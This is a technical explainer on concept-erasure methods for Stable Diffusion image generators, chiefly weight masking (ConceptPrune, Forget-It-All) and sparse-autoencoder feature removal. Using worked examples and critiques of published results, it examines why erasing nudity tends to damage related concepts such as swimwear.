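# Neuron masking for unlearning in image generators, and its effect on related concepts such as nudity and revealing clothing

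## What neuron masking is, and why nudity is a hard case

Neuron masking is a method for making an image generator unable to draw a chosen concept, such as a golf ball, the style of Van Gogh or a naked body. Users run the generator on prompts with and without the concept, find the few internal parts that respond most strongly to it, and set those parts to zero. They don't retrain the network or change the rest of it. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) mainly removes one concept at a time, and *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many concepts at once.

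People are interested in such methods because image generators learn from billions of web pictures that nobody has checked one by one, and the resulting models can produce explicit images and close imitations of an artist's work. The operator, meaning whoever runs the generator, usually wants to remove one kind of image and keep everything else. This is fairly easy for golf balls but harder for nudity, because swimwear, underwear advertising, dance and much ordinary summer photography look very similar to it. Most published experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, old open models from 2022.

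### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. A denoising network, the U-Net, works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a decoder expands the finished latent into pixels. In the paper's text-to-image model, the latent for a 256 by 256 pixel picture is a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position.

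During training, the U-Net receives the prompt and a latent with random noise added, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the U-Net to predict and remove part of it. Chavhan et al. and Deng et al. both use 50 such steps. The same U-Net, with the same weights, performs every step. A weight set to zero is therefore normally zero at all 50 steps and at every position in the picture, and cannot be switched off only where there is skin.

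The U-Net consists of convolutional blocks and transformer blocks, and most masks apply to the transformer blocks. Each of these has a self-attention layer, through which the positions of the latent exchange information with one another, a cross-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Cross-attention is where the prompt comes in:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

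The queries Q come from the latent, the keys K and values V come from the encoded prompt, and d is the length of a query vector. At each position in the latent, the layer compares the query with the key of every prompt vector, and the better the match, the more of that vector's value it adds at that position. The word "bikini" can therefore affect the torso without changing the sky.

The feed-forward layer then processes each position by itself. If z is the vector at one position, the layer computes

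$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z' = W_2 h$$

The first matrix spreads z over a larger number of entries, the nonlinear function σ passes some of them on and damps others, and the second matrix combines the results into the output z'. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these layers. Masks are usually applied to the second matrix, W₂, because in both papers' tests pruning it removed concepts more reliably than pruning the attention layers.

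### Three things that papers call a neuron

The word "neuron" has no settled meaning in this literature, and the differences matter for what a mask does.

In the older sense, a neuron is a unit, meaning one number that a layer computes, such as a single entry of h. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses this sense for the outputs of an activation function in the U-Net's convolutional blocks. Chavhan and colleagues use "weight neuron" for something smaller, a single entry of W₂, which links one unit to one output. They warn that this differs from a neuron in the sense of a layer's output. Deng and colleagues also score and remove single weights.

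*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a feature of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that represents an activation vector with a few active features from a long list, then rebuilds the vector from them. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the rebuilt vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The autoencoder in *OrthoEraser* has 3,072 features, four times the number of entries in the activation vector.

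To see what setting each of these to zero does, suppose a small layer has two units, with values 2 and 1. The first output is three times the first unit plus half the second, and the second output is the first unit plus four times the second, so the layer produces the vector (6.5, 6).

| Set to zero | What goes missing | Output, formerly (6.5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The first unit | Its contribution to both outputs | (0.5, 4) |
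| The weight from the first unit to the first output | Its contribution to that output only | (0.5, 6) |
| A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 | The vector (3, 4), taken from the whole output | (3.5, 2) |

Switching off a unit is the same as setting a whole column of W₂ to zero. Switching off a single weight changes less, because the unit still contributes to all the other outputs. Shi and colleagues instead remove a feature by subtracting its strength times its direction from h. The size of the change therefore depends on how active the feature is in that picture, and nothing changes when the feature is inactive.

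A weight mask is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weight matrix it modifies. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives a new matrix that the operator can save and distribute as part of an ordinary model. Most feature methods instead need the autoencoder to run alongside the generator, as *PEAK* (2026) points out.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, use "neuron" even more broadly, treating an entire linear module, including its weight matrix, as one "Unit Neuron". A claim that a concept sits in "a few neurons" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the author is using.

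### What unlearning means here

Unlearning in an image generator means stopping the model from producing a concept. The wider field of machine unlearning often has a stricter aim, which is to remove the influence of particular training data. A model can meet the looser definition and still hold traces of the concept internally. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) looks for these traces by comparing internal responses before and after an edit.

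The main alternatives to masking are fine-tuning, closed-form edits and output filters. Fine-tuning trains the model further until it avoids the concept, which takes computing time and may change many weights. Closed-form edits need no training because they solve an equation for new cross-attention weights. Output filters block finished pictures without changing the generator, which can work on a web service but offers little protection once other people have a copy of the model.

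To succeed, any unlearning method must remove the target concept and preserve other concepts. Li and colleagues divide the concepts to be preserved into related ones, which resemble the target in meaning or appearance, and unrelated ones. The division is useful because a generator that has unlearned nudity may still draw buses and churches very well but no longer be able to draw swimwear.

### The nude and the bikini

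A picture of a nude adult on a beach and a picture of the same adult in a bikini can share the same pose, body outline, skin, light and sand. They differ in a garment that covers a small part of the picture. The operator wants the generator to stop producing the first picture but keep producing the second.

To find the weights for an object such as a golf ball, Deng and colleagues contrast a prompt such as "a golf ball on the table" with the prompt "a table". The golf ball is an addition to the scene, and one can hope to find weights that deal with it. For nudity, the two prompts differ in the word "naked", which mostly removes clothes and shows more of the body. The weights that respond more strongly to the nude prompt may well be weights for skin and body shape, which the generator presumably also needs to draw a person in a bikini. Whether this happens has to be tested, but nothing in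 the way the prompts are contrasted prevents it.

Some methods don't use masks but face a similar difficulty when choosing a replacement concept. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) replaces "naked" with "clothed". This pair is sensible if the only aim is to remove nudity, but it doesn't specify what should happen to concepts in between, such as bikinis.

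An edit meant to remove nudity can also remove much more than swimwear. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) separately measures what it calls semantic collapse, where no recognizable person remains in the picture after nudity is erased. A test that looks only for nudity would count such a picture as a success.

### Superposition

The overlap described so far comes from what the two pictures show. A second kind could arise from how networks store features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and these directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another. A single unit then takes part in several features, which may be unrelated.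 The features also interfere with each other, because each active feature adds a faint false signal to others. Networks can tolerate this interference as long as most features are absent most of the time.

In one experiment, a small network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

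If the pentagon is turned so that one feature, such as nudity, lies along the first unit, setting that unit to zero removes the feature completely. The two neighbouring features, 72 degrees away, keep 95% of their length, and the two on the far side keep 59%. All four now lie along the second unit, so each neighbour points the same way as one of the far features and differs from it only in strength. A mask aimed only at nudity therefore damages four other concepts, which need not resemble nudity.

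The two kinds of overlap need different remedies. If nudity and swimwear share units only because the network has too few to give each concept its own, decomposing the activations more finely, for example with a good sparse autoencoder, might separate them. If they share a feature for bare skin because both pictures contain bare skin, a finer decomposition won't help by itself. The operator would then have to find what represents the missing garment, or the combination of a body with the absence of clothes, and it is not obvious that any single weight or feature does.

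It is uncertain how much of this carries over to Stable Diffusion. Elhage and colleagues worked with tiny networks and artificial data, and they say it is very unclear what to generalize to real networks. Shi and colleagues apply the idea to image generators. They hypothesize that sensitive and harmless content share parts of the activation space, and that a significant portion of collateral damage, the loss of content that was meant to survive, results from this overlap. This hypothesis is reasonable and would explain why suppressing a few well-chosen neurons can spoil other content. But a picture can also deteriorate after an edit for other reasons, for example because nude and harmless pictures can both show skin.

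### How researchers measure the result

Nearly all the experiments use some of the same few measures. I2P is a set of 4,703 real prompts that are likely to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet is a detector that marks exposed body regions, and the NudeNet count is the number of regions it finds in a set of pictures. Deng and colleagues count eight kinds of region, including feet, armpits and belly, which a bikini also leaves bare. They accept a detection when the detector's confidence exceeds 0.6, and unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 743 in their test. For objects, forgetting accuracy is how often an image classifier still finds the erased class in pictures prompted for it, so a lower figure means more complete removal. Preserving accuracy is the same measure for classes meant to survive, so higher is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, as the cosine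 similarity between numerical representations of the two. FID measures the distance between two sets of pictures, and a lower value means they are more alike. For the second set, Rombach and colleagues used real photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, whereas Shi and colleagues describe FID as the shift away from the unedited model. Researchers usually compute both CLIP score and FID on COCO captions, so these scores reflect general image quality more than the quality of swimwear images.

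The operator with the two beach pictures needs to know three things. The first is whether the generator uses the units and weights that respond to nudity only for nudity, or also needs them for skin, bodies and clothes. The second is how the mask affects pictures of related concepts, especially revealing clothing. The third is whether the edit still works, without increasing damage elsewhere, when the operator adds violence, a painter's style and dozens of other concepts to the list.

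## Scoring the weights and choosing which to remove

Building a mask requires a rule for choosing which weights to set to zero. ConceptPrune (Chavhan et al.) and Forget-It-All (FIA; Deng et al.) each provide a rule that needs no training. Both methods score every weight in W₂ twice, once for prompts with the concept and once for prompts without it, and remove weights that score highly with the concept and lower without it. They differ in how they compute the scores and how large a difference they require between the two.

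### How ConceptPrune selects weights

ConceptPrune starts with pairs of prompts, each made up of a target prompt that includes the concept and a reference prompt that leaves it out. For the style of Van Gogh, one pair is "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", and the other pairs replace the cat with 19 other everyday things. For nudity, the two prompts differ only in the word "naked". The generator makes both pictures of a pair from the same random noise, so the U-Net receives identical latents at the first denoising step, and any difference in its activity comes from the prompt. From the second step on, the latents differ too, so differences in activity reflect both the prompt and the picture formed so far.

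At each step, Chavhan and colleagues record the units that feed W₂, for every prompt and at every position in the picture. They reduce all the values of one unit to a single number, the norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score of the weight that links unit j to output i is then

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert H_j \rVert_2$$

where H_j is the list of recorded values of unit j. The formula comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, and it has a simple meaning. Zeroing the weight takes W_ij times H_j away from output i, so the score is exactly how far that output moves, measured over all recorded positions. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores because the network can best do without them. ConceptPrune takes weights from the other end of the list.

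Each row of W₂ holds all the weights that feed one output. ConceptPrune calls a weight a "skilled neuron" at a given denoising step if its score under the target prompts is in the top k% of its row and higher than its reference score. It repeats this test over the early steps, the first ten of 50 for objects and styles, and removes every weight that qualified at any of them. For nudity, Chavhan and colleagues list a k of 1% and nine steps. The finished mask applies at all 50 steps.

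Here is the calculation for an invented row of four weights at one step. With k at 50%, two of the four can be marked.

| Weight | Norm, target | Norm, reference | Score, target | Score, reference | In the top half? | Higher for target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No | No |
| −0.2 | 11 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

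Only the weight −0.2 meets both conditions, so it is set to zero and the row becomes 0.5, 0, 0.8, 0.1. The weight 0.8 has the highest target score, but its score on the reference prompts is even higher, so it stays. The weight 0.1 is more active for the target than for the reference, but it stays because its target score is not in the top half.

Both scores of a weight contain the same factor |W_ij|, so the second condition holds exactly when the unit's norm is larger under the target prompts, however small the difference. This is a weakness because ConceptPrune can remove weights that ordinary pictures rely on almost as much as the target pictures do. In the example, if the reference norm for the weight 0.8 were 2.9 instead of 3.5, its reference score would be 2.32, just below its target score of 2.4, and ConceptPrune would remove it as well.

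This could matter a good deal for nudity, because the norm also grows with the area over which a unit is active. Suppose a unit has the value 1 wherever there is bare skin and 0 elsewhere, and skin covers 400 positions in the nude picture and 100 in the clothed one. The norms are 20 and 10, so the unit passes the comparison in every row of W₂, even though it responds to skin identically in both pictures. A reference prompt about a bikini wouldn't help. If skin covered 350 positions, the reference norm would be 18.7, which is still less than 20. Stable Diffusion may not contain such a simple skin unit, but if it does, ConceptPrune cannot distinguish it from a unit for nudity.

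### What Forget-It-All changes

FIA keeps the general plan and changes each step of it. Its score, which Deng and colleagues call saliency, multiplies the ConceptPrune score by a cosine:

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 \cdot |\cos(X_j, Y_i)|$$

X_j is the list of values of unit j over all positions, and Y_i is the list of values of output i. The cosine is close to 1 when the two rise and fall together across the picture, and 0 when they are unrelated in this way. U is the length of the weight's contribution when projected onto the output. Without the absolute value signs, the scores of all the weights in a row would add up exactly to the norm of the output, so the score describes how much each weight contributes to the output.

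To see the effect of the cosine, suppose that three weights contribute (3, 3), (2, −2) and (−2, 2) to an output at two positions. The second and third contributions cancel, so the output is (3, 3). ConceptPrune's formula gives the weights scores of 4.2, 2.8 and 2.8, whereas FIA's gives 4.2, 0 and 0. Deng and colleagues regard contributions like the last two as noise. This is reasonable if both weights are kept or both are removed. But removing just one would change the output to (1, 5) or (5, 1), so a zero score doesn't mean that a weight is harmless to remove. Their ablation study, in which they change parts of the method one at a time, doesn't isolate the cosine, so it is hard to say how much the cosine helps.

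The comparison between prompts changes more. FIA generates several pictures with the concept prompt and several with a base prompt, which plays the role of ConceptPrune's reference prompt. At each step it computes

$$S_{ij} = \max(0,\ \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

Here μ_c is the weight's mean saliency with the concept, μ_b is the mean without it, and σ_b is the standard deviation without it, which measures how much the saliency typically varies between base pictures. A weight gets a positive score only if the concept raises its saliency by more than this variation, and larger increases give higher scores. For example, leaving the cosine aside, the weight 0.8 from the altered row has saliency scores of 2.4 and 2.32, a difference of 0.08. If its base saliency varies by 0.2 between pictures, FIA gives it a score of zero, and the weight stays.

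The same formula could in principle protect the imaginary skin unit, depending on the base prompt. Compared with bikini pictures, a weight of 1 from this unit has means of 20 and 18.7, and with a standard deviation of 2 it scores zero. Compared with clothed pictures, the means are 20 and 10, and the weight scores 8. Deng and colleagues use base prompts for nudity that name a person and don't mention clothing, so the amount of skin depends on what the generator draws by default. Base prompts about swimwear seem an obvious thing to try, although the difference to detect would be much smaller.

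Deng and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say the weights that pass show a "statistically significant increase". With ten pictures per prompt and the same normally distributed variation under both prompts, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations. A weight with the same true mean under both prompts would then exceed the required gap by chance about 1.3% of the time, which is not negligible when the method ends up selecting around 1% of the weights. Combining many steps should remove some of these weights, but not all, because every step uses the same pictures.

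Where ConceptPrune removes a weight that qualifies at any early step, FIA looks for weights that respond persistently. It combines the steps as

$$A_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{mean of } S_{ij} \text{ over the steps}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of steps at which } S_{ij} > \tau)$$

The threshold τ is set separately for each layer and step so that the top 5% of the layer's scores exceed it. Suppose a weight scores 5 at one of 50 steps and zero at the rest. Its mean score is 0.1 and it exceeds the threshold at 0.02 of the steps, so the average of the two is 0.06. A weight that scores 0.2 at every step, and exceeds the threshold each time, gets 0.6. ConceptPrune's rule could remove the first weight because of its score at a single step, whereas FIA ranks it far below the second.

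The formula gives the share of steps and the mean score equal weights of one half, but they don't have equal influence because they are on different scales. The share always lies between 0 and 1, while the mean score can be any size, depending on how large the layer's weights and activations are. The share therefore determines almost all of the result in a layer where typical scores are around 0.001, and very little of it in a layer where they are around 10.

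Finally, FIA ranks the weights twice, within each row and across the whole layer, and masks only those in the top 1% of both rankings. (The percentage varies for objects and styles.) Suppose a layer has two rows, with A values of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 3, 2, 1, 1, and the cutoff is the top quarter. The row ranking selects 9 and 3 and the layer ranking selects 9 and 8, so only 9 is masked. The row ranking thus limits how many weights any one output can lose. The mask can still be uneven across outputs, contrary to what Deng and colleagues suggest, since the second row in this example loses nothing.

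In Deng and colleagues' nudity test, the double ranking left 32 NudeNet detections, against 42 with the row ranking alone and 49 with the layer ranking alone. For ten objects, the classifier still found the erased class in 1.9% of pictures with both rankings, 2.4% with rows alone and 2.8% with layers alone. These results are puzzling because, at the same percentage, the weights on both lists are a subset of the weights on either one, so the double ranking removes fewer weights and should normally erase less. Perhaps Deng and colleagues adjusted the percentages to make the masks equally large, but they don't say so. The differences in nudity detections are also small compared with the unedited model's 743 detections.

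When the operator wants to remove several concepts, FIA adds a rule that keeps a weight in the model if it was selected for many of them. For nudity alone, the steps above produce the whole mask.

### Which layer to prune

ConceptPrune and FIA also apply their procedures to other parts of the generator. ConceptPrune reports the reduction in the number of pictures with nudity, while FIA reports the number of exposed body regions.

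| Where the weights are removed | ConceptPrune: fewer nude pictures | FIA: detections left (743 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrix, W₂ | 94.1% | 32 |
| First feed-forward matrix, W₁ | 67.8% | 56 |
| Cross-attention keys | No figure | 126 |
| Self-attention values | No figure | 190 |
| Self-attention keys | No figure | 205 |
| Cross-attention values | 46.2% | 240 |
| Text encoder | 9.1% | No figure |

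In both tests, pruning W₂ worked best for removing nudity, followed by W₁ and then the attention layers. W₂ was also best for objects in both tests, but the order of the other layers differed. When Deng and colleagues removed ten object classes at once, the classifier still found them in 1.9% of pictures after pruning W₂, 7.0% after pruning W₁, 38.9% after pruning the cross-attention keys and 73.4% after pruning the values. Chavhan and colleagues removed four classes one at a time. Pruning W₁ worked better than pruning the cross-attention values for parachutes and French horns, but worse for tench, a fish, and English springers, a breed of dog. The classifier's accuracy on springers was 0% after pruning W₂, 32.8% after pruning the values and 46.2% after pruning W₁. Pruning the text encoder reduced it to 1.0%, but accuracy on the other classes was only 42.3%, compared with 93.7% after pruning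 W₂.

Chavhan and colleagues also offer a reason for W₂'s advantage. They compared the norms of the most active 1% of input units in the U-Net under target and reference prompts. The average norms differed clearly for the units that feed W₂, but not for the inputs of the other layers. If a layer's inputs hardly change when the concept appears, a method that looks for such changes has little information for choosing which weights to remove.

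It is unclear how much better W₂ is than W₁. The difference is large in ConceptPrune's test. In FIA's, pruning W₁ still removes 92% of the detections, but the pictures match ordinary COCO captions slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 30.50 instead of 31.18. Findings on cross-attention keys also differ. Chavhan and colleagues left the keys out of the comparison because pruning them distorted objects and textures. Deng and colleagues report a CLIP score of 31.40 after pruning them, which is no worse than the unedited model's 31.34. Both findings could be right, since the CLIP score can miss damaged textures.

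Some of FIA's figures for the attention layers may be unreliable. After the cross-attention values were pruned, the detector marked buttocks 40 times and male genitalia 45 times, up from 29 and 7 for the unedited model. It would be strange for a nudity mask to raise these counts unless it also made the pictures harder for the detector to read. Several CLIP scores in the same test are also higher than the unedited model's, up to 32.00. The ranking of the layers is probably sound because ConceptPrune's test supports much of it, but the exact counts are less reliable.

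Nudity does pass through cross-attention. Chavhan and colleagues found that UCE, a closed-form edit that changes only cross-attention weights, reduced nude pictures by 85.6%, compared with 46.2% when they zeroed weights in the value matrices. Calculating new values for these weights evidently works better than removing a few of them. The selection procedure is also poorly suited to the cross-attention keys and values because it is built around changes in the picture. The inputs to these matrices are the encoded prompt, which is the same at every denoising step, so their scores depend on the wording of the prompt and not on the picture.

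Li and colleagues describe another method, NeurErase, that does act on cross-attention values. It finds concept-related neurons and deactivates them only in the early denoising steps, whereas a saved weight mask applies at every step. The evidence thus supports W₂ well as the place to zero weights permanently, but is much weaker support for the claim that the generator stores its concepts there.

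### How many weights, steps and samples

The operator must also choose k, the percentage of weights to remove. Chavhan and colleagues tried values from 0.5% to 5% for each concept. They measured removal by how well pictures still matched prompts for the concept, and preservation by how well the generator followed COCO captions. The results they plot are for Van Gogh, where 2% or 2.5% gave a good balance. They used 2% for styles and objects and 5% for switching the gender of people in pictures. For nudity, they list 1% in their settings but 2% in their comparison of layers, with the same 94.1% reduction, so it is unclear which value produced that result.

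Deng and colleagues use 1% for nudity. Most objects need only 0.7%, but parachutes, golf balls and gas pumps get 3% because they are harder to remove. They advise starting with the recommended percentage and raising it if the generator still draws the concept.

Neither approach takes related concepts into account. An operator who follows FIA's advice raises the percentage until nudity disappears, and one who follows ConceptPrune's also checks the effect on ordinary scenes. A setting could therefore badly damage the model's ability to generate swimwear and still look like the best compromise. A simple improvement would be to repeat the search using swimwear prompts to measure preservation.

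Both methods produce small masks. Chavhan and colleagues found that skilled neurons make up less than 3% of the weights in W₂, which they put at less than 0.12% of the whole model. Li and colleagues counted about 0.99 million weights in a ConceptPrune mask for parachutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 0.09% of the total. The number of weights removed is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because both methods choose weights that contribute a lot to their outputs. Removing 1% of the weights this way can change a picture far more than removing 1% at random.

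Chavhan and colleagues tried every number of steps from 1 to 15 and looked at the resulting pictures, with a painting in the style of Van Gogh and a parachute in a park as examples. The mask missed some of the necessary weights when they used very few steps, and the pictures visibly deteriorated when they used more than ten. Their union rule makes this deterioration likely, since each extra step can add weights to the mask but never takes any away. Deng and colleagues likewise found that scores from the first ten steps are enough in most cases.

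The preference for early steps fits the suggestion by Chavhan and colleagues that the generator determines style and objects early and adds fine detail later. If so, early steps may not distinguish well between a nude and a person in a bikini. The latent is still mostly noise at that stage, and a small garment might not have taken shape yet, even though the body and its pose have. The selected weights would then tend to be those for bodies. This is only a guess, but comparing masks from early and late steps on swimwear prompts could test it.

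The number of pictures used for scoring turns out to matter little. In its description of the method, FIA's paper gives 50 per concept, but the experiments used ten. Deng and colleagues also tried other numbers:

| Pictures per concept | Nudity: detections left | Ten objects: still recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 35 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 33 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 32 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 32 | 1.9% |

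With a single picture, the mask removes nudity almost as well as with ten. One picture has no variation, so the standard deviation in FIA's contrast presumably drops out, and the score becomes a plain difference between two pictures. The comparison with ordinary variation therefore contributes little to removal. It might still help protect other content. The CLIP scores in this test also hardly change, but they are too general to show whether it helps preserve swimwear.

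### Masks learned by gradient descent

Scoring methods evaluate weights one at a time, with all the others in place, and then remove hundreds of thousands at once. The combined effect can differ from what the separate scores suggest, as with the two contributions that cancel. An alternative is to train the mask. Yang, Cao and Xu developed an early version of this approach for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*.

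Yang, Cao and Xu first looked for units connected with a concept by comparing the original model with one that an earlier method had fine-tuned to avoid that concept. In each layer, they picked the five units whose activity had fallen most. These units became active again when an attacker found a suitable prompt. They chose to remove weights rather than switch the units off permanently, because a unit may serve several concepts, for instance by controlling a colour or a material. They let training determine which weights to remove.

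The difficulty is that gradient descent works by making small changes, and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. They therefore gave every weight a trainable number m and calculated a soft mask from it:

$$M(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta m}}$$

With η at 10 and m starting at 1, every mask entry begins at 0.99995, so the model is almost unchanged at first. Training then adjusts m while the original weights stay fixed. After training, entries above 0.5 are rounded to 1 and the rest to 0. Because the curve is steep, only values of m between about −0.22 and 0.22 produce entries between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits how much the rounding changes the model.

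Training minimizes the squared difference between the masked model's noise prediction for the unwanted prompt and a substitute prediction. Yang, Cao and Xu took the substitutes from two existing fine-tuning methods, ESD and AC. ESD starts from the original model's prediction for an empty prompt and moves away from its prediction for the concept. AC uses the prediction for a more general prompt, so the substitute for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" is the prediction for "a cute little cat". The mask covers weights and biases in the convolutional and linear layers, so the method doesn't have to restrict itself to W₂ in advance.

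This approach accounts for how the weights work together, since each training step uses the whole masked network. But its objective covers only erasure and has no term for preserving the images from other prompts, so how much those images change depends on where training starts and when it stops. An operator could add such a term, for example by requiring the masked model to match the original on prompts about bikinis. This option is probably the main advantage of learned masks for closely related concepts, because the scoring formulas have no comparable way to specify a list of things to keep.

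SalUn, a method from the same period by Fan and colleagues (2023), uses a mask differently. It calculates gradients, which indicate how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the training objective, and marks the weights with a large effect. It then fine-tunes only the marked weights, none of which has to become zero. Chavhan and colleagues note that methods of this kind, meant to make a model forget one set of data and retain another, require a lot of computation. In a test by Li and colleagues on removing parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, SalUn changed about 430 million weights, 40% of the model, and took five hours, compared with 23 minutes for ConceptPrune. SalUn therefore has little in common with methods that remove a small fraction of the weights, although both involve a "saliency mask".

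### Selecting whole modules

Li and colleagues also have a selection procedure, CeFlune, modeled on brain scanning. Comparing scans of a person doing a task with scans of a person at rest helps to find the brain regions that respond to the task. CeFlune likewise compares the generator's runs on a prompt for the concept with its runs on an empty prompt. It selects entire linear modules rather than units or single weights.

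For each module, CeFlune calculates one number per denoising step that roughly describes how evenly activity spreads over the module's outputs compared with its inputs. It averages this number over 60 random seeds, which gives one curve for the concept and one for the empty prompt. It then uses a rank correlation test to check whether the two curves rise and fall together. If the correlation isn't statistically significant, CeFlune selects the module and fine-tunes it rather than zeroing it.

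CeFlune's test is questionable because it treats a non-significant correlation the same way whether the curves really differ or there are too few steps to show that they are related. The empty prompt is also a very broad reference. For nudity, the comparison would pick up modules that respond to people in general, because an empty prompt doesn't mention a person. For parachutes, CeFlune selected six modules, but these contain 11 million weights, about 11 times as many as ConceptPrune's mask.

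The same paper also tests how well the older selection rules carry over to newer models. ConceptPrune and FIA had already been applied to Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model that still uses a U-Net. Deng and colleagues report good results there, with 38 of 799 detections remaining. Li and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer. After nudity removal, the detector found no nudity in any test picture, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 25.37 to 15.34, so the pictures no longer had much to do with their captions. The same happened with all five other concepts they tried. SalUn, which they also adapted, kept a score of 25.29 and left 80.5% of the test pictures free of detected nudity. A better adaptation of ConceptPrune might do less damage, but its layer, percentage and number of steps all come from tests on models with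 a U-Net, and an operator with a newer kind of model would have to repeat those tests.

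## Switching off sparse-autoencoder features instead of weights

If a weight helps to draw both nudity and swimwear, a mask must either remove it for both or keep it for both. Some researchers therefore edit activations instead, the numbers that the network computes while it makes a picture. An activation edit can depend on the prompt, the denoising step and the position in the picture, so in principle it can change a nude body and leave the sea behind it unchanged. It can also act along any direction in activation space, which would help if the network stores concepts in superposition, because a concept's direction then doesn't line up with any one unit. Most of these methods look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder.

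### How a sparse autoencoder works

In symbols, the autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths z and rebuilds it as x̂:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b and calculates one score per feature. There are more features than entries in x, often several times more. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets all the others to zero, which is what makes the code sparse. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions. Training minimizes

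$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term trains "dead" features, which no longer rank in the top K, to help with the reconstruction too. The loss doesn't refer to nudity or any other concept, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

A small example shows what removing a feature leaves behind. Suppose x has two entries and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let K be 1 and the offset be zero, and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. For x = (3.5, 4), the scores are 3.5, 4 and 5.3, so only the third feature stays active. The decoder returns 5.3 times (0.6, 0.8), or (3.18, 4.24). Removing the feature by subtracting this vector from x leaves (0.32, −0.24), the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

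For x = (4, 0), the first feature is the strongest and the third has strength zero. Removing the third feature therefore changes nothing if the method uses the strength from the current activation.

### Removing nudity with one feature

He, Weng and colleagues (2025) present Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure (SNCE) in *A Single Neuron Works*. Their autoencoder reads the output of the ninth transformer block in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, before the prompt reaches the U-Net. They prefer to edit the text encoder because this stops the concept early, the text encoder involves no random noise, and its vectors are smaller and take less computation to process. The autoencoder has 3,072 features, 32 of which can be active at each token (a word or part of a word).

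To find the feature for nudity, He and colleagues had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". After scaling the feature strengths to a common length, they score each feature by

$$s_i = f_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{ij}$$

where N is the number of token positions, z_ij is the strength of feature i at position j, and f_i is the number of positions at which the feature is active. The average already reflects how often the feature is active, so the formula counts frequency twice. Over 20 positions, a feature with strength 0.2 at ten of them and a feature with strength 1 at two of them both average 0.1, but their scores are 1 and 0.2. The method therefore favours features that persist through the prompt over those that respond strongly to one word.

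A feature qualifies only if its score is above zero for the prompts with nudity and exactly zero for the reference prompts, which have none. This is much stricter than the comparison in ConceptPrune, where a slightly larger norm is enough. It is possible only because TopK sets most features to exactly zero. However, a feature that ranks 33rd, one place below the cutoff, is also set to zero, so a zero doesn't prove that the feature is unrelated to ordinary bodies. A feature for revealing clothes could also score zero for "a photo of a woman" and still activate for "bikini". If an operator added swimwear to the reference prompts, the zero rule would exclude any feature that both nudity and swimwear activate.

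He and colleagues rank the qualifying features by score and subtract the best one, or the best few, from the text embedding h:

$$h' = h - \lambda \sum_{i} z_i\, d_i$$

Here d_i is the feature's decoder direction and λ controls the strength of the edit. SNCE takes the strengths z_i from a list of nudity words, apparently not from the user's prompt. If so, it subtracts the same vector from every prompt, including prompts about churches. In the small example, the harmless activation (4, 0) would become (0.82, −4.24) at λ = 1, even though the feature was inactive there. The damage is presumably smaller in the real text encoder, because a single direction is a smaller part of its high-dimensional space.

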